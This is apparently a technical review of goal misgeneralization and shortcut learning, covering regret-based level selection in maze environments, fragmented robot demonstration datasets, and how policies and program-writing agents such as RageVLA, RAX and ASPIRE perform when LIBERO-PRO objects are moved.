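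Let V(π; θ) be the expected discounted reward of policy π on level θ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. On each distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible reward. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best.

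The first theorem covers this kind of training. If α ≤ ε, some policy meets the training standard but, after deployment, pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than βC of the true reward.

The policy constructed in the proof pursues the proxy on every level. It loses more than C but at most 1 on distinguishing levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. After deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. For example, if α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.5 after deployment.

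The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but whether training produces it depends on the network's inductive bias, which the theorem does not model.

### Choosing levels by regret

The second theorem concerns training that selects levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the policy earns:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

On the 7 by 7 grid, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the agent starts at (1, 1) and the goal is two steps up, at (1, 3). The best policy earns 0.9. The "go to the corner" policy moves right along the bottom row and then up the last column, so it misses the goal, earns 0 and has a regret of 0.9. Its regret is 0 when the goal is in the corner. A procedure that selects levels for high regret will therefore keep choosing levels with the goal outside the corner until the policy stops going there.

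Let Λ be a mixture of levels and G(π; Λ) the average regret on it. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst case is smallest:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ).

If the policy can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so this minimum is 0. By the theorem, a policy within ε of the minimum then has an average regret of at most ε on the worst mixture of the available levels, and therefore at most ε on the mixture it meets after deployment.

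If the policy observes only part of the level, as in CoinRun's scrolling view, zero regret may be impossible. The bound then grows by the unavoidable regret on the worst mixture minus that on the deployment mixture.

The designer does not need to know the proxy in advance, but the available levels must include some that distinguish it from the intended goal, and the reward must be correct on those levels. Selecting levels by regret also works better than selecting levels where the policy earns little reward. A maze in which walls enclose the cheese gives every policy zero reward, and therefore zero regret. Selecting for low reward favours this maze, although the policy has nothing to learn from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that, for this reason, training on the levels with the lowest rewards can still produce goal misgeneralization.

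### Random and regret-selected mazes

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built 13-by-13 mazes with randomly placed walls. The policy saw the whole maze. Most training levels had the cheese in the top-left corner, while a share α had it in a random square. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the policies with the cheese placed at random.

Ordinary training, known as domain randomization, draws new levels from the generator at these fixed rates. The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on those. One of them, prioritized level replay, can store only levels that the generator has produced. Another, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits moved walls or the mouse's starting square but never moved the cheese out of the corner.

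Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible reward on a level. In a maze, a shortest-path algorithm gives it exactly. When no such algorithm is available, the methods use the highest reward the agent has earned on that level.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Random levels | Levels selected by regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Goes to the corner | Goes to the corner, unless edits can move the cheese |
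| From 0.001% to just under 1% | Goes to the corner | Varies by method; ACCEL with exact regret finds the cheese throughout |
| 1% | Goes to the corner | Finds the cheese with every method |
| About 10% | Finds the cheese | Finds the cheese |

With random levels, the share needed depended on the task. About 1% was enough when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. In a maze of keys and chests, where the proxy was collecting keys, the share needed was again about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret avoided the proxy in all three tasks at every positive share tested.

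Some policies found the cheese only when it was in part of the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested single policies on 122 levels with the same walls and start but the cheese in different squares. The region where the mouse found the cheese grew with the share of distinguishing levels and with more advanced selection methods. A designer who tests only a few target positions could therefore mistake partial success for evidence of a general rule.

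When distinguishing levels were very rare, the weaker regret-based methods failed because they had too few of these levels to store and repeat. When there were none, every regret-based method failed unless its edits could create some.

The other failure came from estimating regret. In the distinguishing levels of the third task, chests were scarce, so the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance. The highest recorded reward was therefore well below the best possible reward, so the levels the agent most needed appeared to have little regret. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels.

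A designer who suspects a location shortcut can randomize the target's position directly, which is simpler and doesn't require estimating regret. Selecting levels by regret is more useful when the level generator varies many features and nobody knows which of them the policy has learned to pursue.

### Narrow and fragmented robot datasets

Robot policies usually learn from a fixed collection of demonstrations, so the designer cannot use a generator to add variety. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million episodes from many separately recorded datasets. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of these datasets, a selection used to pretrain several well-known policies.

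Xing and colleagues passed the first image of each episode through pretrained image networks and measured how widely the resulting features spread. Features from each robot dataset spread far less than those from common collections of photographs. Even DROID, whose creators aimed for diversity, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The robot datasets also barely overlapped with one another, which the researchers call fragmentation.

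In such a collection, the look of a scene shows which dataset it comes from, and therefore which task is likely. Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently reached for a Coke can instead, which is a task found only in another dataset.

A simple model shows how variety weakens the link. Suppose two datasets of equal size share no values of the relevant factor u, such as the target's position, or of the irrelevant factor v, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each dataset, u and v are independent. The normalized mutual information is 0 if the factors are independent overall and 1 if each determines the other. Here it equals

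2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (D + 4).

I(u, v) is the mutual information, H is the entropy in bits, and D is the sum of four entropies, those of u and v within each dataset. If each dataset has one position and one viewpoint, D is 0 and the result is 1. If each dataset has four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, so D is 8 and the result is 1/3.

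However, the viewpoint still narrows the target to four of the eight positions, so variety within each dataset does not remove the link. The datasets also have to overlap. Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound that falls as the datasets share more values and reaches zero when they share all of them. But sharing values is not enough if their frequencies differ. If the target is on the left in 90% of episodes in one dataset and 10% in the other, and the camera is high in the same proportions, a high camera still predicts a target on the left.

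Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO by pairing each of two ranges of viewpoints with its own set of object positions, then swapping the pairings. When the ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies relied on the viewpoint and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance and eventually produced some successes. Adding object positions also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not a purely visual one.

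More variety can make shortcut learning worse if the variation is tied to the task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving every task its own, the MiniVLA policy fell to zero success on unfamiliar combinations of task and viewpoint. The same would apply to positions if a designer moved the target often but always moved the same bowl with it, because the bowl's position would still predict the target's.

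Training data can break the link between viewpoint and task without including every combination of the two. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, to the training data for the real robot that had used the viewpoint to choose its task. When the viewpoints of the two original tasks were swapped, the robot's success rate rose from 20% to 75%, and it no longer chose its task by viewpoint. Generating artificial images of the old demonstrations from the other viewpoint instead raised success to 55%.

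These controlled experiments are small, and the irrelevant factor was the camera rather than the target's location. They do not show which links policies exploit in Open X-Embodiment as a whole. But they support combining each target position with many settings of everything else when collecting demonstrations.

### RageVLA: global positions and rearranged scenes

The strongest evidence for varying positions in the training data comes from Singh and Kanjilal's RageVLA, a policy with world-frame input. It receives a list of objects with their classes, orientations and positions in global coordinates. It also receives the gripper's pose relative to the robot's base, a compact description of the wrist camera's view, and one vector each for the overall image and the instruction. The policy could learn a location shortcut from this input, but the varied positions in the training data make the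 shortcut useless.

The data start from 50 human demonstrations for each of LIBERO's 130 tasks. Singh and Kanjilal cut each demonstration into phases, such as approaching, grasping and placing, and assign each phase to the object it acts on. They then place the object somewhere else and move the demonstration with it:

T̃_e,t = T̃_o T_o⁻¹ T_e,t.

T_e,t is the gripper's original pose at time t, T_o the object's original pose and T̃_o its new one. The product T_o⁻¹ T_e,t gives the gripper's pose relative to the object, and multiplying by T̃_o converts it back to world coordinates.

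Suppose a mug is at (50, 0) cm and the gripper is at (40, 0), so the displacement from mug to gripper is (−10, 0). If the mug moves to (30, 20) and makes a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the displacement becomes (0, −10), which puts the gripper at (30, 10).

The formula assumes a movement that works in one place also works in another. An object-centred frame would build this symmetry into the input, but here it shapes the data instead. Singh and Kanjilal also replay every generated demonstration in the simulator and keep only those that complete the task, which removes cases where limited reach or a collision breaks the symmetry.

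In about 70% of attempts, the generator puts objects anywhere within the arm's reach and furniture anywhere on the table, with new orientations. In the rest, it uses smaller displacements. The generator also moves tasks to other LIBERO scenes and tables, and a language model wrote 20 paraphrases of each instruction. This produces 132,610 training demonstrations, about 20 times the original number. No demonstration was designed to swap two objects, so the layout in the swap test is only one of many that random placement can produce.

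The table shows success rates on LIBERO-PRO's tests of swapped positions and changed tasks. For changed tasks, π0.5's figures come from the re-evaluation in which it received the correct instruction.

| Model and test | Goal | Spatial | Long | Object | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RageVLA, swapped positions | 36% | 53% | 51% | 94% | 59% |
| π0.5, swapped positions | 38% | 20% | 8% | 17% | 21% |
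| RageVLA, changed task | 20% | 51% | 42% | 96% | 52% |
| π0.5, changed task | 22% | 53% | 18% | 10% | 26% |

RageVLA averages 55% over the two tests, while none of the six earlier models on the benchmark's leaderboard exceeds 11%. π0.5 would average about 24% if it were given the correct instruction, so RageVLA's lead is smaller than the official scores suggest. RageVLA does no better than π0.5 on the Goal suite, so its advantage comes from the other three suites.

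It achieves this with 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5. A version with an action network three times as large averaged 56%, so size does not seem to limit performance.

The policy is robust only to the kinds of variation in its training data. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary the objects' colours or textures during training. In Long suite tests with changed object appearance, RageVLA succeeded in 45% of episodes and π0.5 in 92%.

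### Whether RageVLA uses the positions

A policy could score well on moved objects by memorizing movements that happen to cover the test layouts. To check this on the Object suite, Singh and Kanjilal gave each object in the list the position and orientation of the next one, while leaving the camera images correct. They ran 200 episodes per condition.

Shuffling the list of positions given to RageVLA lowered its success rate from 96.5% to 21.5% in LIBERO's original layouts and from 96.5% to 3% in the swapped layouts. A policy that returned to remembered places would still have succeeded in the original layouts, so RageVLA was using the positions it received.

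Removing the list left success at 96.5% in the original layouts but lowered it to 69% in the swapped ones. Singh and Kanjilal explain that the policy can also locate objects from its other inputs. The lower success in the swapped layouts suggests that, without the list, the policy is still somewhat biased towards the usual places. The 30% of attempts with small displacements may have left those places overrepresented in the training data.

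Moving the target in steps gives a direct comparison with π0.5, whose success had declined steadily with distance.

| Target displaced by | RageVLA, along x | RageVLA, along y | π0.5, along x | π0.5, along y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 98% | 99.5% | 91% | 92% |
| 14 cm | 88% | 94% | 59.5% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 90.5% | 83.5% | 39.5% | 18.5% |
| 28 cm | 86.5% | 49.5% | 10.5% | 7% |
| 35 cm | 44.5% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

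Along x, RageVLA's success rate changes little up to 28 cm, as it should for a policy that follows a relational rule. Along y, it succeeds only about half the time at 28 and 35 cm, even excluding the episodes that no policy could solve.

RageVLA therefore shows that a policy can cope with moved objects without relative coordinates, but not that global coordinates work as well as relative ones. A version with positions measured from the gripper might need fewer demonstrations. The comparison with π0.5 also combines the effects of the new data and the new inputs, because π0.5 learned from the original demonstrations. Singh and Kanjilal did not test these effects separately, which would require training an ordinary policy on the rearranged scenes and RageVLA's network on the original ones.

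The results come from one training run in simulation. The object detector relies on a calibrated camera and learned from the simulator's exact labels, which a real robot would need to get from another source. Its median error on new layouts was under 3 mm.

### Reasoning models and programs on swapped positions

Policies can also improve on the swap test without training on varied positions. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter language model on LIBERO's ordinary tasks. Before each movement, the model receives the camera images and the arm's state, reasons in text and outputs a displacement for the gripper. Its only reward is for completing the task.

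The reasoning model succeeded in 74.4% of standard LIBERO episodes, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. With swapped positions, its success rate was 57.5%, while π0.5's fell to 20.8%. Neither had trained on swapped layouts, so the reasoning model's advantage cannot come from more varied positions in its robot training. Tang and colleagues suggest that it keeps the original language model's ability to interpret a scene and an instruction. The two systems also differ in size and training method, so this explanation remains untested. The reasoning takes about 4.3 seconds per movement even on fast hardware. Tang and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 80.6% of standard LIBERO episodes, but they did not test it with swapped positions.

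Other systems use a language model to write a robot program. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RAX. Its agent practises each task for up to 20 episodes in ordinary layouts, using colour and depth cameras, and revises its code after failures. The finished program runs without the language model and locates every object again in each episode. RAX succeeded in 76.0% of episodes with swapped layouts when it had not practised on any, and in 84.4% when it had practised on up to five per task.

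ASPIRE (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also writes and debugs programs. With Claude Opus 5.5, it averaged 99% over 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks, half with swapped positions and half with changed goals. ASPIRE debugs its programs on separate layouts with the same kind of change, so this score measures how well it solves a swapped task after practice. RAX's 76.0% is better evidence of what happens when objects move unexpectedly.

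| System | Practice on swapped layouts | Success with swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | none | 20.8% |
| VPP2, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene changes | none | 42.3% |
| Reasoning model of Tang and colleagues | none | 57.5% |
| RageVLA | random layouts, no deliberate swaps | 59% |
| RAX | none | 76.0% |
| RAX after further practice | up to 5 episodes per task | 84.4% |
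| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 99%, averaged with changed goals |

The language model makes a large difference. On the Goal suite with swapped positions, Lu and colleagues obtained 15% with GPT-6 Luna, 56% with Claude Opus 4.6, 78% with the open-weight Kimi K3 and 99% with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did almost as well as Opus 5.5 and cost about $12 per task instead of $18.

In one task, the robot had to push a plate to the front of the stove, and the swap put a bowl and a box in the way. The program written by Opus 4.6 pushed without moving the plate and never succeeded. The one written by Opus 5.5 cleared the obstacles first and succeeded in 84% of episodes. The new layout therefore required a different sequence of movements, in addition to finding the moved target.

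Two other systems support the general pattern. *HarnessPAI* (2026) reports 98.6% on the Object suite with swapped positions, compared with 29.8% for π0.5. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a trained planner with 9 billion parameters reached 71.0% on swaps and changed tasks combined, while a vision-language-action model working alone reached 50.0%.

A program can contain a location shortcut too. The coding agent in *RHO* (2026) succeeded in 50.6% of swapped episodes on the Goal suite and 53.0% on Spatial, but in only 12.2% on Object. Its program for the Object tasks included a grasping sequence that the agent had fitted to the object's usual place, which failed when the object was elsewhere. Unlike a network's weights, the program is readable, so a designer can search it for fixed coordinates before running a test.
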